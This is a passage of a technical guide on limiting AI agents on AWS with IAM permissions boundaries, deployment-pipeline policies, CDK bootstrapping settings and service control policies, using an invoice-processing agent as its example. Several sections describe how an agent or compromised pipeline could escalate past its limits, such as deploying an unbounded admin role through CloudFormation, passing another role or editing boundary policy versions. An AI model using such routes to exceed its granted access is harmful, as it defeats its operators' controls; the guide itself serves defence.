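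AWS suggests several ways to shorten a policy, such as merging statements and replacing `ec2:DescribeInstances`, `ec2:DescribeTags` and `ec2:DescribeSubnets` with `ec2:Describe*`. The wildcard also matches any future EC2 action whose name begins with "Describe", so it is safer in a deny than in an allow.

### How wide to make it, and how many agents it should cover

A boundary that copies the role's policy exactly is the tightest possible, but every change to the agent needs two edits, often by two teams. Reviewers who see many small, harmless requests may start approving them as readily as users approve permission prompts, and the boundary will then widen whenever the policy does. A boundary that is too wide avoids this extra work but doesn't block anything.

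A reasonable middle course is for the boundary to allow everything on the job list, including the annual tasks, and for the role's policy to allow only what the agent needs now. AWS recommends a similar division for agents, in which the role and its boundary set broad limits and the session sets limits for a particular operation. The application team can then add `dynamodb:UpdateItem` to the role's policy on its own when finance wants the agent to correct records, but must ask the security team before adding another bucket.

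The team can check whether the boundary is too broad by asking what would happen if the agent used every permission in it. AWS tells builders to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. `dynamodb:UpdateItem` adds little risk, because the agent can already overwrite a record with `dynamodb:PutItem`. `dynamodb:DeleteTable` could destroy every record, and the job never requires it, so it does not belong in the boundary.

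A company with many agents can write a boundary for each one or have several roles share a boundary. AWS suggests writing boundaries for categories such as automation or analytics and letting developers choose among them. Agents that share a boundary can still have their own roles, which AWS places just above the lowest of its maturity levels for agent permissions.

Sharing one boundary among several agents saves work, but the boundary then has to allow everything that any of them needs. If the invoice agent shared a boundary with an agent that pays salaries, a bad edit to the invoice agent's policy could give it access to `payroll`. A mistake in the boundary would also affect every agent that uses it.

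Tags, which are labels that a company puts on its AWS resources and roles, can reduce this problem. A shared boundary can include the following condition:

```json
"Condition": {"StringEquals":
  {"aws:ResourceTag/agent": "${aws:PrincipalTag/agent}"}}
```

AWS replaces the expression in braces with the value of the `agent` tag on the role that makes the request. The statement then allows each agent to use only resources with a matching tag. This works only where a service supports these conditions, and only if neither the agents nor the people who build them can change the tags.

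Sharing a boundary among several agent roles reduces the number of policies to maintain. An agent that handles money or personal data probably justifies its own boundary, while a group of agents that only search public documents can share one. AWS's quotas are rarely a reason to share. By default, an account can have 1,000 roles and 1,500 customer managed policies, and in May AWS (2026) doubled the maximum for each from 5,000 to 10,000. AWS automatically approves requests for increases up to the maximum.

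### The invoice agent's boundary

This boundary covers the agent's job in `eu-west-1`, the AWS Region in Ireland. `MODEL-ID` is a placeholder for the chosen model's identifier.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInvoices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "KeepInvoiceRecords",
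      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["dynamodb:PutItem", "dynamodb:GetItem", "dynamodb:UpdateItem"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/Invoices",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/agent": "invoice"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CallOneModel",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID"
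    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyOtherData",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:*", "dynamodb:*", "secretsmanager:*"],
      "NotResource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/*",
        "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/Invoices"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyRiskyActions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:*", "organizations:*", "sts:AssumeRole",
        "s3:Delete*", "s3:Put*", "dynamodb:Delete*"],
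      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyOtherRegions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringNotEquals": {"aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

`Sid` is an optional name for a statement. Without white space, the policy has a little over 1,000 characters, about a sixth of the limit.

`ReadInvoices` lets the agent open files in `invoices-in` but not list them, so whatever starts the agent has to supply the file name. If the company encrypts the bucket with its own KMS key, the team must add a statement that allows `kms:Decrypt` on that key.

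With `KeepInvoiceRecords` in the boundary, the agent's policy could later be extended to let it look up and correct records, which the policy does not currently allow. The statement applies only while the `Invoices` table has the tag `agent` with the value `invoice`. Removing the tag therefore stops the agent's ordinary access to the table. That is the tag's only purpose here, since the statement already names the table.

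`CallOneModel` allows a single model. A wider statement could allow a family of models and avoid an edit at each upgrade, but a new model may read invoices differently, and the security team may want to know before an agent that records payments changes models. The statement has no tag condition because the company can't tag a model that belongs to AWS (the model's ARN has no account number, which indicates AWS ownership).

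The other statements are explicit denies, which also override grants in resource-based policies. `DenyOtherData` uses `NotResource`, which applies a statement to everything except the resources listed. It denies access to every secret, every other table and every other bucket (including the `payroll` bucket), even those that the company creates later.

`DenyOtherData` exempts the files in `invoices-in` and the `Invoices` table, so `DenyRiskyActions` protects them. It denies every S3 action that begins with "Delete" or "Put" and every DynamoDB action that begins with "Delete". It also stops the agent from changing IAM or switching to another role, whose permissions this boundary would not limit. The hosting service can still start the agent because the service calls `sts:AssumeRole` itself. If the agent's own code has to start a narrower session for each task, the team must make an exception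 for the role it assumes.

`DenyOtherRegions` blocks any request the agent sends to another Region. This can block requests to some Bedrock models, which are offered through an inference profile that may route a request to several Regions. For these models, the boundary has to allow the profile and the model in each of those Regions, and `DenyOtherRegions` has to exempt them.

### Comparison with AgentCore's execution role

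The boundary above is too narrow if the company hosts the invoice agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, AWS's service for running agents. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* describes an execution role for agents packaged as container images. The boundary allows only one of the 19 actions in that role's policy, `bedrock:InvokeModel`.

| Purpose | AWS's documented role | The invoice agent's boundary |
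|---|---|---|
| Calling models | All foundation models in all Regions, and all of the account's Bedrock resources in one Region | One model in one Region |
| Fetching container images | All image repositories in the account in one Region | Nothing |
| Writing logs | The logs of all AgentCore runtimes in the account in one Region | Nothing |
| Sending metrics and traces | Metrics in one namespace, and all traces | Nothing |
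| Obtaining identity tokens | Three operations | Nothing |
| Reading and writing business data | Nothing | One bucket and one table |

AWS's policy has to work for many customers, which probably explains its wildcards. A customer who copies it and adds permissions for invoices gets a working agent that can also call any model and fetch other agents' images. The boundary can allow the hosting actions more narrowly. For an agent named `invoice` in AgentCore, the team adds these statements to the list:

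```json
{"Sid": "FetchImage", "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ecr:BatchGetImage", "ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:eu-west-1:111122223333:repository/agent-invoice"},
{"Sid": "WriteLogs", "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["logs:CreateLogGroup", "logs:DescribeLogStreams",
    "logs:CreateLogStream", "logs:PutLogEvents"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/aws/bedrock-agentcore/runtimes/invoice-*"},
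{"Sid": "SendMetrics", "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "cloudwatch:PutMetricData", "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"cloudwatch:namespace": "bedrock-agentcore"}}},
{"Sid": "OtherHosting", "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ecr:GetAuthorizationToken", "logs:DescribeLogGroups",
    "xray:PutTraceSegments", "xray:PutTelemetryRecords",
    "xray:GetSamplingRules", "xray:GetSamplingTargets"],
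  "Resource": "*"}
```

These statements omit `logs:PutResourcePolicy`, which AWS's role allows on the agent's own logs, because an agent should not control resource-based policies unless it needs to. The team should check that nothing in its set-up depends on this action.

They also omit the token operations, including `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId`, which issues a token for any user name the caller supplies without verifying the user's identity. AWS's own sample role allows this operation, but AWS advises customers to deny it explicitly in production when their application has signed tokens to use instead. The invoice agent does not act for individual users. AWS's separate sample role for agents deployed directly as code has no token permissions, which suggests that an agent can run without them.

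Many teams will use the default execution role that the AgentCore console can create instead of writing their own. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that this default role gave agents excessive permissions until at least September 2026, when AWS addressed the problem.

In August, AWS (2026) also released role manager, an optional IAM feature that creates roles for supported services. AgentCore now uses it in accounts that have it switched on. For a defined task, role manager grants only the actions the task needs. It grants broad access for open-ended work, such as running a customer's own code, according to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*. For example, a Lambda function gets the managed policy PowerUserAccess, which covers AWS services generally but not IAM management. AWS tells customers to narrow these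 roles before production.

Role manager creates ordinary IAM roles, so the team can set this boundary on one of them. The team should still replace PowerUserAccess with a narrower policy.

### Attaching the boundary

After testing the policy, an administrator saves it as a managed policy and sets it as the role's boundary with two commands:

```text
aws iam create-policy --policy-name agent-invoice-boundary \
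  --policy-document file://boundary.json
aws iam put-role-permissions-boundary --role-name agent-invoice \
  --permissions-boundary arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-invoice-boundary
```

Using the similar command `attach-role-policy` here would be a mistake because it attaches the document as an ordinary identity-based policy. That would leave the role without a boundary and immediately grant the agent every action the document allows, including any intended for future tasks, such as `dynamodb:UpdateItem`.

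The agent can't remove the boundary while working under `agent-invoice`, because `DenyRiskyActions` denies every IAM action. Other roles in the account can still remove the boundary or edit its policy if they have the necessary IAM permissions.

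## Keeping agents and pipelines from working around the boundary

A permissions boundary applies only to the role it is attached to, so an agent that switches to another role, or starts a program that runs under one, gets that role's limits instead. The invoice agent can't do either, because its boundary denies `sts:AssumeRole` and every IAM action. But whatever creates `agent-invoice`, attaches its policies and releases new versions of the agent's code needs permissions that the agent lacks.

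Suppose the application team's pipeline, which builds and releases code automatically, runs under a role called `invoice-deploy`, and a coding agent writes much of that code. If `invoice-deploy` can create any role, an agent that makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction could have the pipeline create a role with AdministratorAccess and no boundary, and then run a program under that role.

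### Creating roles only with an approved boundary

AWS solves this problem for IAM users in its example with Zhang. His administrator, María, wants him to create users for the company without giving any of them more access than she has approved. She writes one boundary policy for the new users and another for Zhang. Zhang's boundary lets him create a user only if he sets the first policy as that user's boundary. When he forgets, AWS refuses the request. He selects the boundary, tries again and succeeds.

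The same arrangement works for roles. In the invoice example, `agent-invoice-boundary` is the limit for new roles, and a second policy, `invoice-deploy-boundary`, is the limit for the pipeline:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ManageBoundedRoles",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:DeleteRole",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
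        "iam:AttachRolePolicy", "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy", "iam:DeleteRolePolicy"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"iam:PermissionsBoundary":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-invoice-boundary"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ManageInvoicePolicies",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["iam:CreatePolicy", "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
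        "iam:DeletePolicyVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-invoice-*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInvoiceRoles",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["iam:GetRole", "iam:GetRolePolicy",
        "iam:ListRolePolicies", "iam:ListAttachedRolePolicies"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoBoundaryRemoval",
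      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoBoundaryPolicyEdit",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion",
        "iam:CreatePolicyVersion", "iam:DeletePolicy*"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-invoice-boundary",
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/invoice-deploy-boundary"
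      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

This policy covers only the pipeline's work in IAM, so the team has to add the other services the pipeline uses. Like any boundary, it grants no permissions, so the pipeline also needs an identity-based policy that allows the same actions.

`ManageBoundedRoles` lets the pipeline create roles and change their policies, but only for roles whose names begin with `agent-invoice` and whose boundary is the approved one. The condition key `iam:PermissionsBoundary` makes the second test possible. What AWS compares with the approved boundary depends on the action:

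| Action | What AWS compares |
|---|---|
| `iam:CreateRole` | The boundary that the request sets on the new role |
| `iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary` | The new boundary in the request |
| `iam:AttachRolePolicy`, `iam:DetachRolePolicy`, `iam:PutRolePolicy`, `iam:DeleteRolePolicy` | The boundary that the role already has |
| `iam:DeleteRole` | The boundary that the role already has |
| `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, `iam:DeletePolicyVersion` | Nothing, because these actions don't support the key |

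If the request sets no boundary, or the existing role has none, the condition fails and AWS refuses the request. The pipeline therefore can't attach policies to an older `agent-invoice` role that has no boundary, but it can set the approved boundary first and then attach them.

The restriction on names protects other roles, including the pipeline's own. Without it, the pipeline could set `agent-invoice-boundary` on any role in the account. That could replace a stricter boundary or stop an unrelated program from working.

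`NoBoundaryRemoval` denies the pipeline permission to remove a boundary from any role. No other statement here allows that action, so this one has no effect yet. It is there in case someone later widens the allowed actions with a wildcard such as `iam:*`.

`NoBoundaryPolicyEdit` is needed from the start. A managed policy can have several versions, but only the default is in force, so anyone who can add a version and make it the default can change the limit on every role that uses the policy as its boundary. Without the explicit deny, `ManageInvoicePolicies` would let the pipeline add versions to `agent-invoice-boundary`, because that name matches the pattern `agent-invoice-*`. The deny also stops the pipeline from restoring an older, broader version of either boundary.

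AWS's blog post on boundaries gives a version of these denies for roles that also lists `iam:DetachRolePolicy`, with the boundary policy as its resource. That entry has no effect because, according to AWS's reference list of IAM actions, `iam:DetachRolePolicy` applies to roles, so a statement that names a policy as the resource never matches it. Copying the example doesn't weaken the protection, since detaching an ordinary policy doesn't remove a boundary.

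The blog post also shows a condition that lists several approved boundaries, which suits a pipeline that releases several kinds of agent. However, the pipeline can then swap any listed boundary for another. If the list includes a narrow boundary for the invoice agent and a wide one for an analytics agent, a pipeline that manages both roles could give the invoice agent the wide one. A separate policy statement for each agent, naming only that agent's role and boundary, prevents this.

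### What the pipeline can still reach

In the María example, AWS warns that Zhang can't use S3 but can create a user who can, so María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3". The same is true of the pipeline. `invoice-deploy` has no permission to read invoices, but it can create a role that reads them and release code that runs under that role. In effect, it has its own permissions plus any allowed by the boundaries it can assign.

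A security team should therefore read both policies together when judging whether `invoice-deploy` is safe. The pattern keeps the pipeline from creating a role that can read `payroll`, but anyone who controls the pipeline can still access the invoices.

The statements in `invoice-deploy-boundary` also restrict only the role that has this boundary, so an engineer with full IAM access under another role can still remove it from `agent-invoice`. An SCP can apply the same denies across whole accounts. AWS's blog post recommends identity-based policies and SCPs for restricting human developers, partly because a developer's varied work may not fit in one boundary. A single-purpose pipeline's work usually fits.

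### Passing a role to a service

When a program creates an agent in AgentCore, it specifies which role the agent should run under, which is called passing a role. The program never receives the role's credentials, but it supplies the code that will use them. AWS therefore advises administrators not to let users pass a role with more permissions than the users themselves should have.

The service checks that the caller has the `iam:PassRole` permission for the role in question. Rules about creating roles don't help here, because the caller may pass a role that someone else created years ago, with no boundary. AWS describes two restrictions, which the pipeline's boundary can combine:

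```json
{"Sid": "PassInvoiceRole", "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals":
    {"iam:PassedToService": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com"}}}
```

`Resource` limits which role the pipeline can pass, and `iam:PassedToService` limits which service can receive it. With this statement, the pipeline can't run a Lambda function under `agent-invoice` or run an agent under the finance director's role.

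AWS advises against using an asterisk as the resource for `iam:PassRole` in most cases, because the caller could then pass any role. A wildcard at the end of a name is safer, but only if every role that matches it has a suitable boundary. According to AWS, the managed policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess allows the caller to pass any role with `BedrockAgentCore` in its name, so a team that uses this policy should keep that string out of the names of powerful roles. The policy also wouldn't let the pipeline pass `agent-invoice`, and the team shouldn't fix the resulting error by using an asterisk.

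Permission to replace a running program's code needs the same care. The program keeps its role, so the caller may not have to pass one, but the new code still gets that role's permissions. The pipeline should be able to update only the invoice agent's code.

### Assuming a role, and where trust policies help

Assuming a role, unlike passing one, gives the caller the role's credentials. The pipeline doesn't need them when it creates roles itself, so its boundary can deny the action:

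```json
{"Sid": "NoRoleSwitching", "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole", "Resource": "*"}
```

An explicit deny is better than leaving the action out, because a trust policy can grant access directly to a session. The pipeline writes the trust policy of every role it creates, so without the deny it might gain access by naming its own session there.

Trust policies work from the other side, by limiting who may assume the role. AWS documents the following policy for an AgentCore execution role, here with the invoice agent's account and Region:

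```json
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [{"Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"Service": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com"},
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333"},
    "ArnLike": {"aws:SourceArn":
      "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:*"}}}]}
```

Only AgentCore can assume a role with this trust policy. The two conditions also require AgentCore to be acting for a resource in the company's account and Region, so another AWS customer can't use the role through AgentCore. Engineers and other agents can't assume the role, even with AdministratorAccess, unless they first change the trust policy.

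The trust policies on the account's powerful roles matter more than the one on `agent-invoice`. Many trust policies name the whole account, using the ARN that ends in `:root`. Any principal in the account can then assume the role if its own policies allow `sts:AssumeRole`, and someone editing an agent's policies in a hurry can easily add that permission. If the trust policy on an administrator role lists only the few roles that need it, the added permission doesn't let the agent assume that role.

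A trust policy protects a role only from principals that can't edit the policy. Editing one requires `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy`, which `invoice-deploy-boundary` doesn't allow. The pipeline can therefore set a trust policy when it creates a role but can't change the trust policy of an existing role. The security team has to make such changes, or the pipeline has to delete and re-create the role.

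### Agents that write infrastructure code

Many pipelines use infrastructure code, which describes the roles, buckets and other resources an application needs, instead of calling IAM themselves. AWS's service for this is CloudFormation, which reads a template and creates the resources listed in it. Developers often produce the template with the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets them write it in an ordinary programming language.

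Before anyone can use CDK in an account and Region, an administrator has to prepare it with the command `cdk bootstrap`. This creates five roles, as AWS (2026) explains in its guide to bootstrapping. Two of them matter most here. The CDK tool assumes the deployment role to start a deployment, and CloudFormation assumes an execution role to create the resources. (This execution role belongs to CloudFormation and is separate from the agent's.) A deployment then runs as follows:

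1. The coding agent writes a program that describes the resources.
2. CDK turns the program into a template.
3. CDK assumes the deployment role and hands the template to CloudFormation.
4. CloudFormation assumes its execution role and creates the resources.

CloudFormation performs the last step with the permissions of its execution role, which has AdministratorAccess by default. The boundary on the coding agent's own role does not limit the execution role. An agent that can do little under its own role can therefore do almost anything by writing it into a template and deploying it. AWS acknowledges that this default "goes against the least privilege principle", and describes the deployment role as effectively an administrator in the version history of its bootstrapping guide.

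The boundary therefore belongs on CloudFormation's execution role. An administrator can set it during bootstrapping and replace AdministratorAccess at the same time:

```text
cdk bootstrap aws://111122223333/eu-west-1 \
  --custom-permissions-boundary invoice-deploy-boundary \
  --cloudformation-execution-policies \
    arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/invoice-deploy-permissions
```

CloudFormation now creates the roles, so `invoice-deploy-boundary` has to limit CloudFormation. The pipeline's own role needs no IAM permissions for this work, only `sts:AssumeRole` on the CDK roles it uses. A pipeline that deploys through CDK therefore needs an exception to `NoRoleSwitching` for those roles.

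AWS's *Secure CDK deployments with IAM permission boundaries* tests a similar set-up. Its boundary allows everything except the actions of AWS Config, a service that checks how resources are set up. It also denies the creation of users or roles without the same boundary. The test had three steps:

- CloudFormation tried to create a Config rule directly. AWS refused, and the error message named an explicit deny in a permissions boundary.
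- The template instead described a Lambda function that would create the rule under a new role. AWS refused to create the role, because the template gave it no boundary.
- The template gave the new role the required boundary. AWS created the role, but refused the function's request to create the rule.

The last two results matter most for a coding agent because they show that it couldn't get the forbidden action done by writing a second program.

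AWS's sample requires the boundary when CloudFormation creates a role but not when it attaches a policy to an existing one, so a template could add permissions to an older role that has no boundary. `ManageBoundedRoles` prevents this because its condition also covers policy changes.

The sample also uses one boundary for both CloudFormation and the roles it creates. That boundary is too wide for the invoice agent, which would have the same limit as the system that deploys it. With two boundaries, CloudFormation can have broad permissions to create resources while the agent's role stays limited to invoices.

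To avoid setting the boundary on each role by hand, a developer can make it the default in the project's `cdk.json` file:

```json
{"context": {"@aws-cdk/core:permissionsBoundary":
  {"name": "agent-invoice-boundary"}}}
```

This setting is only a convenience. The file is part of the project, so a coding agent can delete the line. If it does, the deployment will fail, because `ManageBoundedRoles` doesn't let CloudFormation create a role without the approved boundary.

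CloudFormation's role may need more permissions than a boundary can list one by one. AWS's *Deployment roles*, which documents a sample coding agent, replaces AdministratorAccess with specific permissions. Activity logs showed 36 actions that the initial review of the code had missed, and the policies went through seven rounds of deployment. The final list filled three managed policies, but a boundary can be only one, so the exact list belongs in the role's ordinary policies. The boundary can use wildcards for services such as AgentCore while listing IAM actions exactly.

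CloudFormation's permission to edit resource-based policies also needs to be narrow. Otherwise a template could grant an agent's session access to any bucket that the agent's boundary doesn't explicitly deny.

### Keeping the boundary through later bootstraps

An engineer can remove the boundary from CloudFormation's role by accident. `cdk bootstrap` normally reuses the settings from the previous run, but the `--no-previous-parameters` option turns this off. AWS's *cdk bootstrap* gives this option as the way to remove a boundary. An engineer who uses it to change some other setting also removes the boundary unless they supply it again.

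Bootstrapping requires permission for every IAM action on every resource, according to AWS's guide, so neither an agent nor a pipeline should be allowed to do it. An administrator should run the command and then check that the role still has its boundary.

Each bootstrap covers one account and one Region. If someone bootstraps a second Region without a boundary, CloudFormation has an unrestricted role there, and a pipeline that can assume CDK roles in any Region can use it. The pipeline's permissions should therefore name the exact roles, such as `cdk-hnb659fds-deploy-role-111122223333-eu-west-1`. The `--trust` option needs the same caution because it lets other accounts deploy into this one, effectively with the permissions of CloudFormation's role.

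### AWS tools that create roles

The AgentCore command-line tool also deploys through CDK. According to AWS's page on AgentCore permissions, whoever runs `agentcore deploy` must be able to assume the CDK deployment and file-publishing roles, and to bootstrap CDK if nobody has done so. For production, AWS advises bootstrapping in advance and writing narrower policies for the CDK roles. Bootstrapping in advance also lets the security team set the boundary before anyone deploys an agent.

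In March 2026, a proposed change to the tool on GitHub, where AWS (2026) publishes it, would have built in more of this protection. Pull request 689 contained a boundary for agents' execution roles and three deny statements for CloudFormation's role:

| Statement | Purpose suggested by its name |
|---|---|
| `ForceExecutionRoleBoundary` | It requires the boundary on agents' roles. |
| `PreventBoundaryRemoval` | It stops CloudFormation from removing the boundary. |
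| `PreventBoundaryPolicyTampering` | It stops CloudFormation from editing the boundary policy. |

María's example uses these same protections. The proposal also limited the policy's references to CDK roles to a single account and added a step-by-step guide for companies. One commenter conceded that "we really do require some crazy permissions atm".

It is unclear whether AWS adopted the proposal, so a team should check its version of the tool in the `aws/agentcore-cli` repository rather than assume that it sets a boundary. The command `aws iam get-role --role-name agent-invoice` shows whether the deployed role has one.

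The AgentCore console can also create an execution role. AWS's sample permissions for this allow `iam:CreateRole` for certain role names without requiring a boundary. A team that wants every agent role to have a boundary should withhold these permissions or add the `iam:PermissionsBoundary` condition, though automatic creation may then fail.

Role manager, the IAM feature that creates roles automatically, checks the caller's permissions for each step, as AWS's *Manage access to role manager* explains. If the caller can create only roles with the approved boundary, role manager shouldn't be able to create one without it for the caller. But when a matching role already exists, role manager returns it, and the caller needs only permission to read roles. The restriction on `iam:PassRole` must then stop the caller from using an older role with PowerUserAccess. AWS recommends switching role manager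 off for production.

### Boundaries that nobody can edit

AWS itself uses permissions boundaries in IAM temporary delegation, which lets a software supplier request access to a customer's AWS account. AWS's *Understanding permissions* distinguishes the supplier's temporary permissions for setting up the product from its long-term permissions for running it. The temporary permissions work like a session policy. During set-up, the supplier can create a role for continuing access, and a permissions boundary limits that role.

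In AWS's example, a supplier of data-processing software uses its temporary permissions to create servers, a bucket and a role. It then uses the role, whose boundary limits it to starting and stopping the servers, reading input data and writing results.

The supplier registers each boundary with AWS in advance, and AWS checks the policy for risks such as privilege escalation. After that, nobody can edit the policy, which removes one of the dangers María has to guard against in her example. A supplier that wants different limits has to register a new boundary and send the customer a new delegation request. A customer's administrator can still remove the boundary from the role.

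The drawback is that every customer gets the same boundary. The boundary can't name one customer's bucket, so the role's own policy has to, and a bad edit to that policy can expose more than it would under a boundary written for that customer.

To change a boundary, the security team can create a new one, such as `agent-invoice-boundary-2`, instead of editing `agent-invoice-boundary`. The team can then add the new boundary to the policies that protect boundaries and move roles to it one at a time. This takes more work than editing a shared policy, but a mistake in the new boundary affects only the roles that the team has moved.

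## Setting organisation-wide limits with service control policies

A service control policy (SCP) can stop even an account's own administrators from removing an agent's boundary, because they cannot edit the SCP. A company normally manages SCPs from its management account, the account that created its organisation in AWS Organizations. All the other accounts are member accounts.

### How limits combine from the root to an account

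An organisation is a tree with a root at the top. This root is unrelated to an account's root user. Organisational units (OUs) below the root group accounts together and can contain other OUs, up to five levels deep. An SCP attached to the root, an OU or an account applies to every account at or below that point.

If the company keeps account 111122223333 in an OU called `Agents`, directly below the root, the requests that SCPs allow there (`P` in the full evaluation rule) are:

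```text
P = A_root ∩ A_Agents ∩ A_account
```

Each `A` is the set of requests that at least one SCP attached at that level allows. A request therefore needs to be allowed by at least one SCP at every level. In an example from AWS's *SCP evaluation*, one SCP at the root allows IAM and EC2, and another at the root allows S3 and CloudWatch. The accounts below can use only those four services, even though their OUs allow everything.

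An explicit deny at any level applies to every account below it. In another of AWS's examples, a policy at the root denies S3 and a policy on one OU allows only S3, so the accounts in that OU can't use any service.

When a company turns on SCPs, AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess at every level of the organisation, and this policy allows everything. Adding a list of allowed services has no effect while FullAWSAccess is still attached at the same level. Detaching FullAWSAccess from the root without a replacement removes all access from every member account. AWS requires at least one SCP at each level, but a policy that contains only denies meets that requirement and still allows nothing.

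For most purposes, AWS recommends keeping one broad Allow statement and restricting it with Deny statements. An overly broad Allow can remove the limits set by a narrower one at the same level, whereas each Deny applies regardless of the others.

### Which principals SCPs do not limit

According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, SCPs do not affect users or roles in the management account, so a company should not run agents there. They do limit the root user of each member account, as well as member accounts that help to administer the organisation.

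Service-linked roles and principals from outside the organisation are also exempt. If a supplier's role reads a bucket in account 111122223333, the company's SCPs don't limit that role, because SCPs apply to the organisation's own principals rather than to its resources.

SCPs can't restrict a few tasks, no matter who performs them. One that could matter for agents is using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay people to do small jobs. A company has to rely on the agent's own policies and permissions boundary to keep it from hiring people there.

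### Quotas and policy elements

On 15 May, AWS (2026) doubled the two main SCP quotas. Administrators can now attach up to 10 SCPs directly to the root, an OU or an account, and each SCP can have up to 10,240 characters. Inherited SCPs don't count towards the 10. An account five OUs deep can therefore have up to 70 SCPs across seven levels, with a total of 716,800 characters, compared with 6,144 for a permissions boundary. AWS does not raise these limits on request. White space counts towards an SCP's size, but the AWS console removes it automatically.

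The policy language has also become less restrictive. In September 2025, AWS began to accept conditions, individual ARNs and the `NotAction` element in Allow statements (AWS, 2025). SCPs can also use `NotResource`, and wildcards can appear anywhere in an action's name. AWS's *SCP syntax* still states that the resource in an Allow statement can only be an asterisk, but that sentence probably predates the change.

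SCPs don't support the `Principal` element. To limit only some of an account's principals, an SCP needs a condition, such as one on the role's ARN.

### Which rules belong in an SCP and which in a boundary

In its guidance for agent builders, AWS reserves SCPs for actions that are "never appropriate regardless of task-level permissions". The two policy types also differ in who can change them and in how much damage a mistake can do:

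| | SCP | Permissions boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All principals in one or more accounts, unless a condition narrows it | The roles that have the boundary |
| Who can change it | The administrators of AWS Organizations | Anyone in the account with the necessary IAM permissions |
| Cost of denying too much | Programs may fail in every account below it | The agents that have the boundary may fail |
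| Cost of denying too little | Each role's own policies and boundary still apply | A bad edit to the role's policy may take effect |
| Rule for the invoice agent | No agent may turn off logging | This agent may read only `invoices-in` |

A rule belongs in an SCP if it applies to every agent, rarely changes, and must hold even if the account's own administrators make a mistake. The names of the invoice agent's bucket and table don't belong there because they apply to only one agent and change too often. If they were in an SCP, the Organizations administrators would have to edit an organisation-wide policy each time finance added a bucket, and a typing error could interrupt programs that have nothing to do with invoices.

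Some rules are worth setting in both a permissions boundary and an SCP. The invoice agent's boundary already denies requests to other Regions, but an SCP can deny them for every role in the account, including any created without a boundary.

The Organizations administrators can also remove all these limits at once by turning SCPs off for the organisation, which detaches every SCP. Turning them on again restores only FullAWSAccess, and someone has to reattach the rest by hand.

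### An SCP for accounts that host agents

The company could attach this SCP to the `Agents` OU and keep FullAWSAccess beside it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectLogs",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["cloudtrail:StopLogging", "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
        "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail", "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors",
        "logs:DeleteLogGroup", "logs:DeleteLogStream"],
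      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyUnusedRegions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": ["cloudfront:*", "iam:*", "route53:*", "support:*"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringNotEquals": {"aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "AgentServicesOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": ["bedrock:*", "bedrock-agentcore:*", "cloudwatch:*",
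        "dynamodb:*", "ecr:*", "kms:*", "logs:*", "s3:*", "sts:*", "xray:*"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"ArnLike":
        {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agent-*"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "StayInOrganisation",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "organizations:LeaveOrganization",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

`ProtectLogs` stops everyone in these accounts from turning off CloudTrail, narrowing what it records or deleting logs in CloudWatch. It does not protect the log files that CloudTrail saves to a bucket. The company should keep that bucket in a separate account that hosts no agents.

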